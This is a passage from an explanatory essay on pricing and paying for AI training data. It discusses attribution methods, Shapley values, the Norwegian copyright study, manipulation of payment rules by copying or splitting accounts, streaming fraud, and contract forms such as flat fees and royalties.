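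Post-training has fewer contributors, and they are known, so measuring what each one added might seem easier. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Nautiyal gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model extra reward for responding to one nonsense word with another, so the attempts that earned the bonus were the known cause of the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without those attempts cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of randomly chosen attempts changed nothing.

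The attribution methods did much worse at finding this cause. They could identify which training steps had changed the model, but so could a ranking based only on gradient size. That ranking used no information about the behaviour, yet it scored 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. Scores for individual attempts changed from run to run, and in one case they changed when Nautiyal generated fresh answers from the same model. After three runs with identical settings, the behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

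This result comes from one small model with an artificial behaviour. Still, if a royalty followed the strength of the behaviour, the person who wrote the training task would earn two and a half times as much after the first run as after the second.

### How fast one share shrinks

Shapley values pay for overlapping work that leave-one-out ignores, but each share still shrinks as more people contribute. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast. For one source among *I* sources, they proved that

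*φᵢ ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) × cᵢ × [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)] / I*

Here *nᵢ* is the size of the source's dataset, *n̄* is the average dataset size, and *cᵢ* measures how much the source differs from the others in ways that affect the score. The sum in brackets grows roughly as log(*I*), so the whole value shrinks as log(*I*)/*I*. The last factor is about 0.28 for ten sources, 0.0075 for a thousand and 0.000014 for a million.

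The proof assumes that the source's own data stay the same while others join, that the other sources are independent draws from one population, and that none exceeds a maximum size. It also assumes that no single item can have an unlimited effect and that small changes in the pooled data cause only small changes in the score. The log(*I*)/*I* rate also requires *cᵢ* to be nonzero, and a source that closely resembles the rest does worse.

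Newspapers that print the same agency reports aren't independent. More importantly, the score in this theory depends only on the mix of the pooled data, not the amount, but a language model usually improves with more text of the same kind. So the formula is a better guide to how credit spreads among many sources than to the value of a whole collection.

It also limits how much a contributor can gain by being different. An equal share of a fixed total shrinks as 1/*I*, so a distinctive source's share exceeds the average by a factor that grows only as log(*I*), about 14 for a million sources. A distinctive blogger would earn several times more than an ordinary one, but usually still very little.

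### Leaving out a whole category

Many of these difficulties ease when the question is about a whole category, such as all newspapers or all novels, instead of one writer. A category's effect is large enough to stand out from the noise, and there are few enough categories that a developer can actually train a model without each one.

At the end of 2023, organisations of rights holders in Norway demanded compensation for the use of their works in training, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence of what those works added to models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report training 17 models of 7 billion parameters each, using 270,000 hours of processor time, and testing them on 28 tasks in Norwegian. The base collection had 40 billion words. The extended one had 82 billion, with the addition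 of publishers' books and newspapers and more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The table shows the average gain over the base model.

| Added material | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The whole extended collection | 6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

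Newspapers and non-fiction overlap much as A and B do. Newspapers alone add 6.37 and non-fiction alone adds 3.22, but together they add only 6.52. Leave-one-out would therefore credit newspapers with 3.30 and non-fiction with 0.15, leaving nearly half the gain uncredited. Shapley would credit them with about 4.8 and 1.7. If the ministry divided a whole fund in proportion to these credits, non-fiction publishers would receive about 4% of it under leave-one-out and 26% under Shapley.

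These figures are rough. De la Rosa and colleagues added each type of material, except the whole extended collection, by training the base model for 10,000 more steps, so some of the gain may come from the longer training. The average also combines quite different tests. Fiction lowered it, so a fund based on this average would give novelists nothing, even though the model trained on fiction wrote the most varied text. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and of understanding plots.

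The effect also depended on the model's earlier training. When training started from Mistral 7B, which had been trained mostly on English, adding the publishers' works made very little difference. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on enough text, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar works. Training on written instructions afterwards also narrowed the gap. The same newspapers could therefore be worth much more to a company training a model from scratch than to one adapting a free model.

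After seeing the study's results, some rights holders wanted to revisit the agreements that allowed the use of their texts, and the library removed about a billion words of newspapers from the collection it had planned to release. Models trained without those newspapers performed about as well, so the newspapers had little leave-one-out value, but their owners could still withhold them.

*Stacked from One* (2026) also supports the general finding that training on good books improves language models. It reports that models predicted text less well when their further training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books. The paper suggests that the quality of professional writing explains this, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation against others, such as the books' subject matter or length.

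Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied how the rest of a collection makes up for a missing part, because developers sometimes withhold data to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. They removed astronomy documents, Chinese text, or nearly all text about the programming language Rust from models' training data. They also trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check. When these models were shown a first check, they ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. Games without check had taught them most of what they needed to choose a good reply, though they still often gave high probability to moves that ignored the check.

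When Marosi and Antal put missing data back, the models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data a new model would need. In one set of chess experiments, the best-trained models needed less than 1% as much, or 3–7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. As the models improved, that fraction fell, but the gap between a model with the data and one without it grew.

Those two trends have opposite effects on price. As models improve, a developer loses more by having no Rust code at all, so Rust programmers who bargained together would have more leverage. But the developer also needs less Rust code, so a small group that sold separately could probably supply enough to avoid most of that loss.

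## Would payment by measured contribution invite manipulation?

Attribution methods treat the works, their owners and the model as fixed. Once payments depend on attribution scores, owners have a reason to change what they submit, and developers have a reason to change the model. A rule that divides credit sensibly when nobody responds to it can therefore work badly for setting prices.

### Copies and split accounts

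Suppose a model scores 10 when trained on either work A or work B, and 11 when trained on both. The Shapley value averages what each work adds over every order in which the works could be added, so it pays each owner 5.5. If A's owner submits a copy of A from a second account, the model still scores 11, but B now comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 10. In the rest it follows A or the copy and adds 1. B's owner is therefore paid (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4, and A's owner collects the other 7.

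With ten accounts, A's owner would get about 9.2 of the 11. If B's owner copies too and both use two accounts, each gets 5.5 again. Copying raises an owner's payment whatever the other owner does, so an owner who refuses to copy loses money when the other copies. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a similar example, in which one copy raises a seller's share from a half to two-thirds.

People can earn credit by copying data they don't own. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Data Value* that anyone who duplicates a whole collection and submits the duplicates as separate data earns exactly half of the total Shapley credit. A stranger who copied both A and B would get 5.5, leaving the two original authors 2.75 each.

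Leave-one-out pays nothing for identical works, so a copier earns nothing. But the same rule lets a competitor reduce an owner's pay to zero by submitting a copy of the owner's work.

People can gain by splitting their data across several accounts, without copying anything. Under Shapley, the Welsh writer and the translator each get $500 of the developer's $1,000. If the writer submits half the sentences from each of two accounts, and the system needs all the sentences, the payment rule counts three indispensable contributors. Each gets $333, so the writer collects $667. With nine accounts, the writer would collect $900.

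*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that no rule can always pay every account its exact Shapley value and also leave people nothing to gain from opening more accounts. Sellers of ordinary data can gain too. In the paper's simulated market of eight sellers, one who split ordinary data among three accounts earned 1.6 times the honest payment.

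### Repairs and what they cost

Burnat and Davidson's fix groups near-identical submissions, keeps one representative of each group, and calculates Shapley values for groups instead of accounts. When A and its copy are in one group, B gets 5.5 again. In the simulated market, a seller who duplicated data and spread it across several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping.

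Grouping copies requires a cut-off for how similar two items must be. A cut-off of 0.95 on the similarity scale removed the gain from copying photographs but failed for news articles, where the copier still earned 1.78 times the honest payment. A cut-off that is too loose merges honest people's work, which can be worse than not grouping at all. Suppose A and B are independent but nearly identical works, and their group earns 10. If the scheme splits that equally among accounts, and A's owner has three accounts while B's has one, A's owner takes 7.5. In one test with many false merges, the manipulator's gain reached 2.46.

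Grouping didn't reduce the gain from splitting an account, because the pieces don't resemble each other. That gain disappeared only when the scheme knew who owned each account. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls account splitting a shell company attack and proposes a rule under which dividing the same data differently doesn't change the total. But the rule assumes the data stay fixed, so a seller could still add copies.

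Another fix is to pay by the Banzhaf value, which averages a work's marginal contribution over every possible set of the other works, weighting each set equally. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists it among the rules that resist copying. In the example, A's owner gets 5.5 with or without the copy, but the copy still cuts B's pay from 5.5 to 3.25 and leaves 2.25 of the 11 unpaid. If the developer scaled the payments up to use the whole 11, A's owner would get about 6.9, and copying would be profitable again.

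Zheng and colleagues use records of how each piece of data was produced. Their rule credits the originals first, then pays derived data only for what it adds to them. A copy therefore earns nothing, but a useful cleaned-up version earns something. This looks like the fairest fix for a company that keeps good logs of its own suppliers. Data scraped from the web has no such records, and copiers would have reason to claim that their version came first.

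### Fake listeners

Music streaming has paid by score for longer than AI training has. Platforms set aside a percentage of their revenue and divide it among songs by their share of streams. The indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) describes how Smith, a North Carolina musician, exploited this. In 2017, he calculated that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day and earn about $1.2 million a year at half a cent per stream.

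A billion fake streams of one song would attract attention, so Smith needed many songs with a few streams each. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", he wrote to two associates in 2018. The head of an AI music company later supplied hundreds of thousands of them. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). In October, a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

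Because the pool was a fixed share of revenue, the money came from other musicians, just as the copier's extra 1.5 comes from B. Smith's case is not isolated. The streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026), and it found that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

Training data would be somewhat harder to fake than listeners. Useless text earns nothing under a score based on real retraining, and in Burnat and Davidson's market a seller who corrupted the labels on some data earned only 57% of the honest payment. Spam is therefore a bigger danger in a pool that pays by the word or file, while the main danger in one that pays by contribution is copies of good work. If a scheme paid for influence on each answer, someone with a flat-price subscription could also request thousands of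 answers in the style of their own work, much as Smith's accounts played Smith's songs.

### Misreported costs

Only sellers know what supplying their data costs them in work or lost privacy. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market where sellers report their costs and an operator uses the reports to decide how much data to take from each. In a simulation with three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

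A seller who overstates its cost sells less, and the operator may buy more from the others to compensate. The others' extra data improve the full model but not the one trained without this seller, so leave-one-out credits the seller for data that others bore the cost of supplying. The developer also buys too little from a low-cost source. In the simulation, the false report under Shapley payments raised the market's combined cost (the buyer's errors plus the sellers' costs) by about 8%.

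Economists have payment rules under which sellers can't gain by lying about their costs. Suppose three doctors offer equally good sets of medical cases that cost them $500, $800 and $900 to write, and the developer needs one set. If the developer pays the lowest bidder's own price, the cheapest doctor will ask for $799. If it instead pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, that doctor gets $800 whether they ask for $500 or $799, and loses the sale if they ask for more than $800.

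The Myerson payment, named after the economist Roger Myerson, extends this to sellers who can supply any amount:

*payment = c × f(c) + ∫ f(u) du, from u = c upwards*

Here *c* is the seller's reported cost per unit, and *f(u)* is how much the developer would buy if the report were *u*. For the cheapest doctor, *f* is 1 below $800 and 0 above it, so the payment is $500 + $300 = $800. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller the benefit their participation brings to everyone else. Without the cheapest doctor, the developer would have to use cases that cost $800 to write, so the VCG payment is also $800. Fan and colleagues prove that Myerson's payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest without making any of them lose by taking part.

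To get honest cost reports, the developer pays $300 more than the cases cost to write. It must also work out what it would have bought at other reported costs or, under VCG, retrain without each seller, which is as expensive and noisy as leave-one-out. The rules can also overpay badly when data are useful only together. If a system worth $1,000 needs data from both the Welsh writer, whose costs are $100, and the translator, whose costs are $300, VCG pays them $700 and $900, a total of $1,600.

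These rules also assume that the operator knows what the data are worth to the buyer. Fan and colleagues prove that when buyers can misreport too, no rule can simultaneously guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation and the best possible trades without an outside subsidy. Developers rarely know what data are worth before training, let alone reveal it. Supplying another copy of an old novel or forum post costs almost nothing, so payment rules that encourage honest reports matter mainly for commissioned work.

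### When the developer changes the model

A developer that owes royalties based on attribution scores has an incentive to lower those scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could do so without cheating. In the test, an independent auditor holds the true training data and the model that customers use, chooses the attribution method, and gives the developer no feedback. The developer controls only how it continues to train the model.

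1. The researchers trained a very small language model, with about 11 million parameters, on 20 popular copyright-free books. It predicts text one character at a time.
2. They treated 15 of the books as work that earns royalties and five as free to the developer, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions.
3. They trained the model further on the 15 royalty-earning books. In the stronger versions they also made it "unlearn" the free books, by adjusting its parameters to predict them worse.
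4. The model continued 200 excerpts. At 1,000 points in these continuations, the auditor ranked the training examples with TRAK or LoGra, and the top 1,000 examples shared each payment equally.

The table gives the model's accuracy on passages from the royalty-earning books that it had not trained on, and the authors' share of each dollar.

| Further training | Accuracy | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
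|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 72 cents | 72 cents |
| On the authors' books | 60.5% | 65 cents (−9.1%) | 67 cents (−6.9%) |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 58.0% | 47 cents (−35.8%) | 61 cents (−15.3%) |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 26 cents (−62.5%) | 60 cents (−16.7%) |

The scores move the wrong way because gradients shrink as the model's predictions improve, which is also why TRAK missed well-learned facts in Yu and colleagues' tests. Suppose further training raises the probability of the right next character from 0.5 to 0.8 in the authors' books, and unlearning lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 in the free ones. The factor of one minus that probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for the authors' books and rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for the free ones. Other things being equal, the free books now look almost four times as influential as the authors' books,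 although the developer has just made the model unlearn them.

Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which data earned more when the model predicted it badly, so a seller might profit from submitting odd text.

The 62.5% figure needs some caution. Keating and colleagues say the model kept its value to the developer, since an AI judge matched its continuations to the right book 82% of the time after the strongest treatment, up from 67%. But the judge only had to pick which of 20 books the text sounded like. Accuracy on the authors' own books fell by more than a quarter, probably because the model had memorised the passages it trained on. Few developers would accept that loss to save on royalties. A developer that deliberately made its model forget *Moby-Dick* would also struggle to present this as routine.

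The 7–9% cut from further training alone is the more worrying result because developers do this kind of training all the time, though even that reduced accuracy somewhat. Nobody knows yet whether the effect is as large in a commercial-size model. Keating and colleagues tested only TRAK and LoGra. The log-odds gradient that Yu and colleagues recommend leaves out the troublesome factor, so it might do better.

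### What an audit could catch

An auditor with access to the data and the model can catch crude cheating, such as a developer hiding some of its training data or submitting a different model for scoring. Identity checks would deter sellers from splitting their data across several accounts, and a search for near-duplicates would catch lazy copying. Implausible volume is also a useful clue. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some American streaming royalties, questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. Even so, the charges came six years after a distributor warned Smith about suspicious streams in 2018.

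Keating and colleagues' auditor did everything right and still underpaid the authors. The auditor could look for disagreement between methods, since TRAK and LoGra both gave the authors 72 cents before the strongest treatment but 26 and 60 cents afterwards. However, scores often disagree even without manipulation, so a disagreement could only prompt further questions. Keeping the method secret doesn't help much, because the underpayment in the experiment occurred even though the developer never knew which method the auditor used.

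The auditor could instead score a copy of the model saved before post-training, but the developer might then train on the authors' books during post-training, which would not affect the saved copy. Retraining without the books is much harder to game because it tests what the model can do, not the size of its gradients, but it is usable only for large groups of works. A group paid this way would still have to divide the money, and if it used attribution scores, its members would have the same reasons to copy and split their work.

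## Can a contract price data whose future uses are unknown?

Contracts already price very uncertain things without attribution scores. They usually combine a sum paid at signing with later payments that depend on results. An oil company pays a landowner for the right to drill before anyone has struck oil, then pays a percentage of the value of the oil it produces. A publisher pays an advance for an unfinished novel, which the author keeps even if the book flops, and pays royalties once sales have covered the advance. A drug company that licenses a compound pays its inventor at signing, even though the compound will probably fail in trials. It pays another sum each time the compound passes a stage of testing, and then a percentage of sales.

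### Why uncertain things can have prices

These contracts work partly because both sides can roughly estimate the odds. An oil company and a landowner can use surveys and nearby wells to judge the chance of a find, and drug companies know how often similar compounds have failed. Sellers of training data have little comparable evidence, because developers rarely publish what a particular archive contributed to a model and keep most prices secret.

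Oil, books and drugs also produce results that both sides can count. Oil flows through a meter, and publishers record the copies they sell. There is no comparable way to measure how much of a model's income came from an archive it trained on, because attribution methods are too unreliable.

Finally, people trade book rights and oil leases repeatedly. A publisher buys hundreds of novels and lets a few successes pay for the rest, while literary agents learn what similar books have sold for. AI developers are like publishers in that they buy many datasets, but a bankrupt airline sells its emails only once. An oil company can also sell its lease to a competitor, which gives others a price to refer to. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares data with land, labour, capital and entrepreneurship, and data are the only one of the five that the owner can't easily turn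 into cash.

Repeated trade can also make a buyer pay more. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a buyer who gains 2 from each new dataset and can spend up to 1 on it. If the buyer expects to buy only once, its best price is zero. Over many purchases its best price rises to 1, because an underpaid seller is less likely to come back. The simulation has sellers leave in proportion to how badly they are underpaid, which nearly guarantees this result. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor who writes medical cases every month, but repeated trade doesn't help the owner of a single old archive.

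### Arrow's problem

Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the same problem with data the verification paradox. Arrow also thought buyers might rely on an average value instead. The owner of an unusually good archive may then refuse to sell.

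Property rights help because an owner who can prevent unpaid use risks less by showing data to prospective buyers. Copyright protects a novel in this way, at least where courts require permission for training. It gives less protection to a company's support tickets because they are mostly facts, and a developer that has seen them may learn enough to commission something similar.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argues that the problem is narrower than it looks. People pay for weather forecasts and financial news all the time without seeing them first, because a seller can usually describe information without giving it away. In Leppälä's account, the most a buyer will pay is

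*price = relevance × capability × reliability*

Relevance is what the correct information would be worth to the buyer, capability is the probability that the seller has it, and reliability is the probability that the seller will pass it on honestly. Suppose a hospital offers a developer 10,000 anonymised scans with confirmed diagnoses. If the developer values a correct set at $1 million and estimates capability at 80% and reliability at 90%, it should pay up to the product of the three, $720,000, without seeing the scans.

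This answer works well for a fact, such as whether a metal resists heat. It works less well for training data because a description of the data doesn't establish how relevant it is to a particular buyer. Ten thousand chest scans could be worth $1 million to a developer with none and almost nothing to a developer with a million. Even a developer that knows what data it already has may need to train on the scans to find out what they are worth.

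### Trials before purchase

The obvious remedy is to let buyers try some of the data. According to *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022), free samples are by far the most common method, and some marketplaces also offer live demonstrations, ratings from earlier buyers, or a sandbox where buyers can use the data but not copy them.

A sample shows whether the scans are legible and the diagnoses plausible. It shows less about what the whole set would add, since a hundred scans may not noticeably change a model even if ten thousand would. The seller may also pick the best hundred. A sandbox solves both problems by using the whole set. In *Try Before You Buy* (2020), a buyer submits its own training method to the marketplace and gets back the exact accuracy it would reach with each dataset.

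A developer may be as unwilling to hand over its model as the hospital is to hand over its scans. Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, avoid both disclosures with multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Their method estimates how much the data would reduce the current model's errors, without retraining it. *SecDVA* (2026) does a similar appraisal, but also keeps the buyer's test questions private and protects against participants who cheat. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, instead propose that AI agents inspect the seller's secret and settle the payment inside tamper-proof hardware. If the secret is worth more than the hardware can safely protect, the seller can still disclose part of it.

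These methods reduce the risk of copying, but they measure only what the buyer tests. *DAVED* (2024) warns that a buyer who picks data by their effect on a small test set tends to pick data that resemble the test. In the worst case, the resulting model is as bad as one trained on the test questions alone. An appraisal also uses the developer's current model, but the developer may keep the data for years.

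Trials create another difficulty if the buyer learns the result and the seller doesn't.

### The $10 million dataset

Suppose a dataset has a one-in-ten chance of adding $10 million to a developer's profit and otherwise adds nothing, so it is worth $1 million on average. The seller doesn't know this and asks for $300,000.

If the developer hasn't tested the data, it accepts the offer and the seller gets $300,000 for certain. If it has tested the data, it accepts only when they are good. That happens one time in ten, so the seller gets $30,000 on average. The seller would then expect to lose money on a dataset that cost $100,000 to make, even though the dataset is worth $1 million on average.

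If the seller instead asks for 30% of the added profit, the developer can sign even after a bad test, because it owes nothing if the data adds no profit. In the good case it pays $3 million, so the seller averages $300,000 whether or not the developer has tested the data.

| Seller's terms | Has the developer tested the data? | Seller's average income |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 flat fee | No | $300,000 |
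| $300,000 flat fee | Yes | $30,000 |
| 30% of added profit | Either | $300,000 |
| $9.9 million flat fee | Yes | $990,000 |

The last row shows what a seller who knew the odds could do. A developer that has tested the data buys only in the good case, so the seller should price for that case and ask for nearly $10 million. This strategy is hard to stick to because nine times in ten the developer refuses, the data being useless, and the seller can't tell whether the developer is bluffing to get a lower price. If the data are worth only $8 million in the good case, a seller who insists on $9.9 million never sells.

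#### Added profit and total revenue

The 30% share is attractive in theory, but somebody has to measure the added profit by comparing the developer's accounts with those of a company that never bought the data. The developer would also decide how much of its salaries and computing bills to deduct when calculating its profit.

Total revenue is much easier to check. If the developer takes in $5 billion a year, a 0.006% share comes to $300,000. If the data prove good and bring in another $10 million, the share rises to only $300,600. The payment hardly depends on the data, so it is effectively a flat fee. A developer that has tested the data would also refuse the deal in the bad case, and the seller would be back to about $30,000 on average.

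A share of revenue works better when one product depends mainly on the data. As with a book, the sales of a voice generator trained on one actor's recordings are a fair guide to what the recordings earned. This doesn't hold for a general chatbot, which is trained on data from many people.

#### Charging for the trial

The seller can also charge for the trial itself. *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025) studies companies that sell machine-learning training, where neither side knows in advance how good the result will be. The buyer pays one price upfront and sees the result, then either pays a second price to use it or walks away. The seller earns the most by charging both prices, and can earn less by charging only one.

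In the example, the seller might charge $200,000 for a trial in a sandbox and another $1 million to take the data away. The developer pays the second price one time in ten, so the seller averages $200,000 + $100,000 = $300,000, the same as with the 30% share. Nobody has to measure profit, because the developer shows that the data are good by paying the second price.

The trial has to be secure, and the developer must not have tested the data already. The developer also needs some idea of the chance of success. If it thought that chance was one in fifty, the trial would be worth only 2% of $9 million, or $180,000, and the developer wouldn't pay $200,000 for it.

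### When the developer knows more than the seller

He, Yang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* that buyers of pretraining data know more about its quality than sellers do, whereas used-car buyers usually know less than the dealer. They build their model of the market around this imbalance. A developer can run small training experiments to find out how good a dataset is, while its owner has only a rough impression.

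In the simplest version, there is one seller, and the developer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that just covers the seller's cost of preparing and transferring the data. The seller accepts because it has no better offer, and the developer keeps the whole gain. The seller learns nothing about the data's quality from the price, because the developer would offer the same amount however good the data were.

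In another version the sellers set prices. Suppose half of all datasets are good and worth $100,000 to the developer, and the other half are worth $20,000. Each seller guesses whether its own data are good and is right 70% of the time. A seller that guesses its data are good puts the chance at 70% and asks for $76,000. A seller that guesses they are not puts the chance that they are good at 30% and asks for $44,000. The developer knows which datasets are good and buys only those. It pays $66,400 on average for data worth $100,000, and pays the lower price when the seller has wrongly guessed that its data are not good.

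Certification by an outside body would help the sellers. If it made their impressions right 90% of the time, they would ask for $92,000 or $28,000, depending on the impression, and the average price of a good dataset would rise to $85,600.

But certification doesn't always help. If the developer needs only one dataset and can choose among a hundred sellers, it will almost certainly find one that has good data but believes they are bad, whichever level of accuracy the sellers' impressions have. With more accurate impressions, that seller is more convinced that its data are bad, and asks for $28,000 instead of $44,000. He and colleagues find more generally that better information sometimes increases the developer's gain before eventually eliminating it.

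The sellers in this model are a little naive because they ask for what they think their data are worth on average, even though a developer that knows the quality buys only the good datasets. A seller who realised this would ask for nearly $100,000 whatever its impression of its data, like the seller who asks for $9.9 million. Competition might prevent this when the developer wants only one dataset, but otherwise it is hard to see why sellers would never learn to do it.

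The model also assumes a single developer that learns the quality perfectly. Pilot experiments are noisier, and a second developer that had run its own tests might bid the price up. Competing bids raise the price less when the seller can supply both developers, since neither has to outbid the other to get a copy.

#### Buyers who know their own models

A developer can also know more than the seller about its own model, and therefore about how much it needs the data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024, revised November 2026) studies a seller in this position. In the paper, the developer pays before it sees the results, and the contract can't refer to them.

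A seller who can't see what each buyer needs would normally offer several versions at different prices, as airlines do with seats. In the paper's example, companies that screen chatbot answers for harmful content want more labelled examples. Company A wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe answers and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Company B wrongly flags 16 and misses 44, so both are right 70% of the time. Company C represents a more common type of buyer that needs the data more.

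Say that each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000. If every company kept its screening program as it was, the seller would do best with three versions:

- a small set for A, at $100,000;
- a set for B at $260,000, which corrects every missed harmful answer but only 55% of the wrongly flagged safe ones;
- the full set for C, at $350,000.

But the companies can adjust their own programs to suit what they buy. If A switched off its flagging, its accuracy would fall to 50%, but all its errors would be missed harmful answers. B's set corrects all of them, so A would reach 100% for $260,000. Once the seller allows for tricks like this, it does best to sell everyone the full set for $300,000, which lowers its average income per company from about $310,000 to $300,000.

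Huang and colleagues prove that a single price for the full dataset is best under a condition on how buyers' error rates are distributed. So a flat price can be a sensible response to a flexible buyer, though sellers might also choose it out of laziness or weakness. The proof assumes that the full dataset removes every error, which real data don't do, and that the seller knows the mix of buyers. It also excludes royalties, so it can't show that a flat price beats a share of the results.

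### Who should carry the risk?

In the $10 million example, a share is the better choice because the developer knows more than the seller. But a share is also risky, and many contributors can't afford that risk.

In the ideal economy Arrow's essay describes, people could insure against anything and would take on risky projects whenever the average return was good enough. In practice, insurance weakens the motive to be careful, as when a fully insured owner neglects fire prevention. Arrow thought the best substitute for insurance against failed research was a large corporation with many small projects, which in effect insures itself. A developer with hundreds of datasets is much closer to such a corporation than a photographer with one. This is a good argument for paying the photographer a flat fee.

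Paying experts by the hour goes further in the same direction. It resembles the cost-plus contracts that Arrow describes, in which the military paid a supplier's costs and a fee because the supplier wouldn't accept the risk. But fixed payments leave creators with no further stake in their data, and Jia and colleagues point out that such creators have no financial reason to keep the data accurate or watch for misuse.

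Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, turn the balance into a formula for musicians whose recordings train a music generator. Each musician gets a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a rate multiplied by an attribution score and the company's revenue. Their recommended rate is

*royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion*

Informativeness is how much a musician's true contribution tends to rise when the score rises by one point. It is normally 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. Risk aversion is how much the musician dislikes unsteady income. With informativeness of 0.8 and risk aversion of 2, the rate is 40%. If informativeness drops to 0.1, the rate falls to 5%, and most of the payment becomes a fixed fee.

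The formula includes a value judgement, that payments ought to follow contributions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a company interested only in profit would pay a flat fee even if attribution were perfect. For example, a musician might value a royalty with an even chance of paying $0 or $2,000 at only $800. The company would have to add $200 to make the royalty worth as much to the musician as a flat fee of $1,000, so the royalty would cost it $1,200 on average. The company gains nothing in return, because in this model it and the musician know the same things. If the company knew more, the musician would have a reason to insist on the royalty.

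They then measured informativeness by training music generators with and without each musician's catalogue. In a test with 22 catalogues of recorded music, fixed fees were best for nearly all the musicians. One attribution method's scores moved in the wrong direction for six of the 22, and another's did for three. Two methods could rank musicians in much the same order and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which matters when the score sets the payment. A second test, on 100 catalogues of melodies and chords, also found current methods too noisy for royalties. The measurements were also unreliable for the distinctive musicians who would gain most from royalties.

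The royalty version of fairshare pricing has the same weakness. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues designed it for developers that are unsure of the result or short of cash. Each dataset has a rate, and the developer pays the combined rate on the gain from all the data it bought. Suppose its existing data bring a gain of $10 million, and it pays 20% of that, keeping $8 million. If a new dataset would raise the gain to $12 million, the developer will accept a combined rate of up to one-third, because it still keeps $8 million. Total payments can rise from $2 million to $4 million.

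The new seller's income depends on how the sellers divide that. If the earlier sellers keep their $2 million, the new one can get up to $2 million. If they instead keep 20% of the larger gain, or $2.4 million, the new one can get up to $1.6 million. The paper requires a fair and transparent rule for the division but doesn't specify one, and its simulations cover only the flat-price version.

### The forms of contract compared

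The table compares six forms of contract. Real contracts often mix them, as a book advance with royalties does.

| Form | Who carries the risk | What someone has to check | Use in later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | The developer, if the data disappoint; the seller misses any unexpected gain | That the developer has paid | Usually free, unless the contract limits it |
| Renewable licence | Both, with a new price at each renewal | Whether the developer is still training on the data | The seller can charge for new training, but old models keep what they learned |
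| Royalty on added profit | Both | What the developer would have earned without the data | Covered for as long as someone can measure the gain |
| Share of a revenue pool | Contributors share the product's fortunes | Revenue, and each contributor's share | Covered if the pool includes the later products |
| Equity | The contributor shares the whole company's fortunes | The number of shares and the company's accounts | Covered, whatever the company does with the data |
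| Payment per use | The seller, if few people want the data | A log of uses | Covered only if each new training run counts as a use |

A flat fee is the easiest to check, and it's the only form that pays a struggling contributor now. Its main weakness is later use. The model of He and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. In it, the computing power needed to solve a fraction *z* of all tasks is

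*C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1*

where *b* is the quality of the data. Suppose better data raise *b* from 0.5 to 0.6. A developer that wants to solve 90% of tasks saves about 54 units of computing power. One that wants to solve 99% saves about 7,800 units, so the same improvement is worth almost 150 times as much. The formula is a simplification, but the direction is believable. A price based on this year's model could be far too low for one that the developer trains three years later on the same files.

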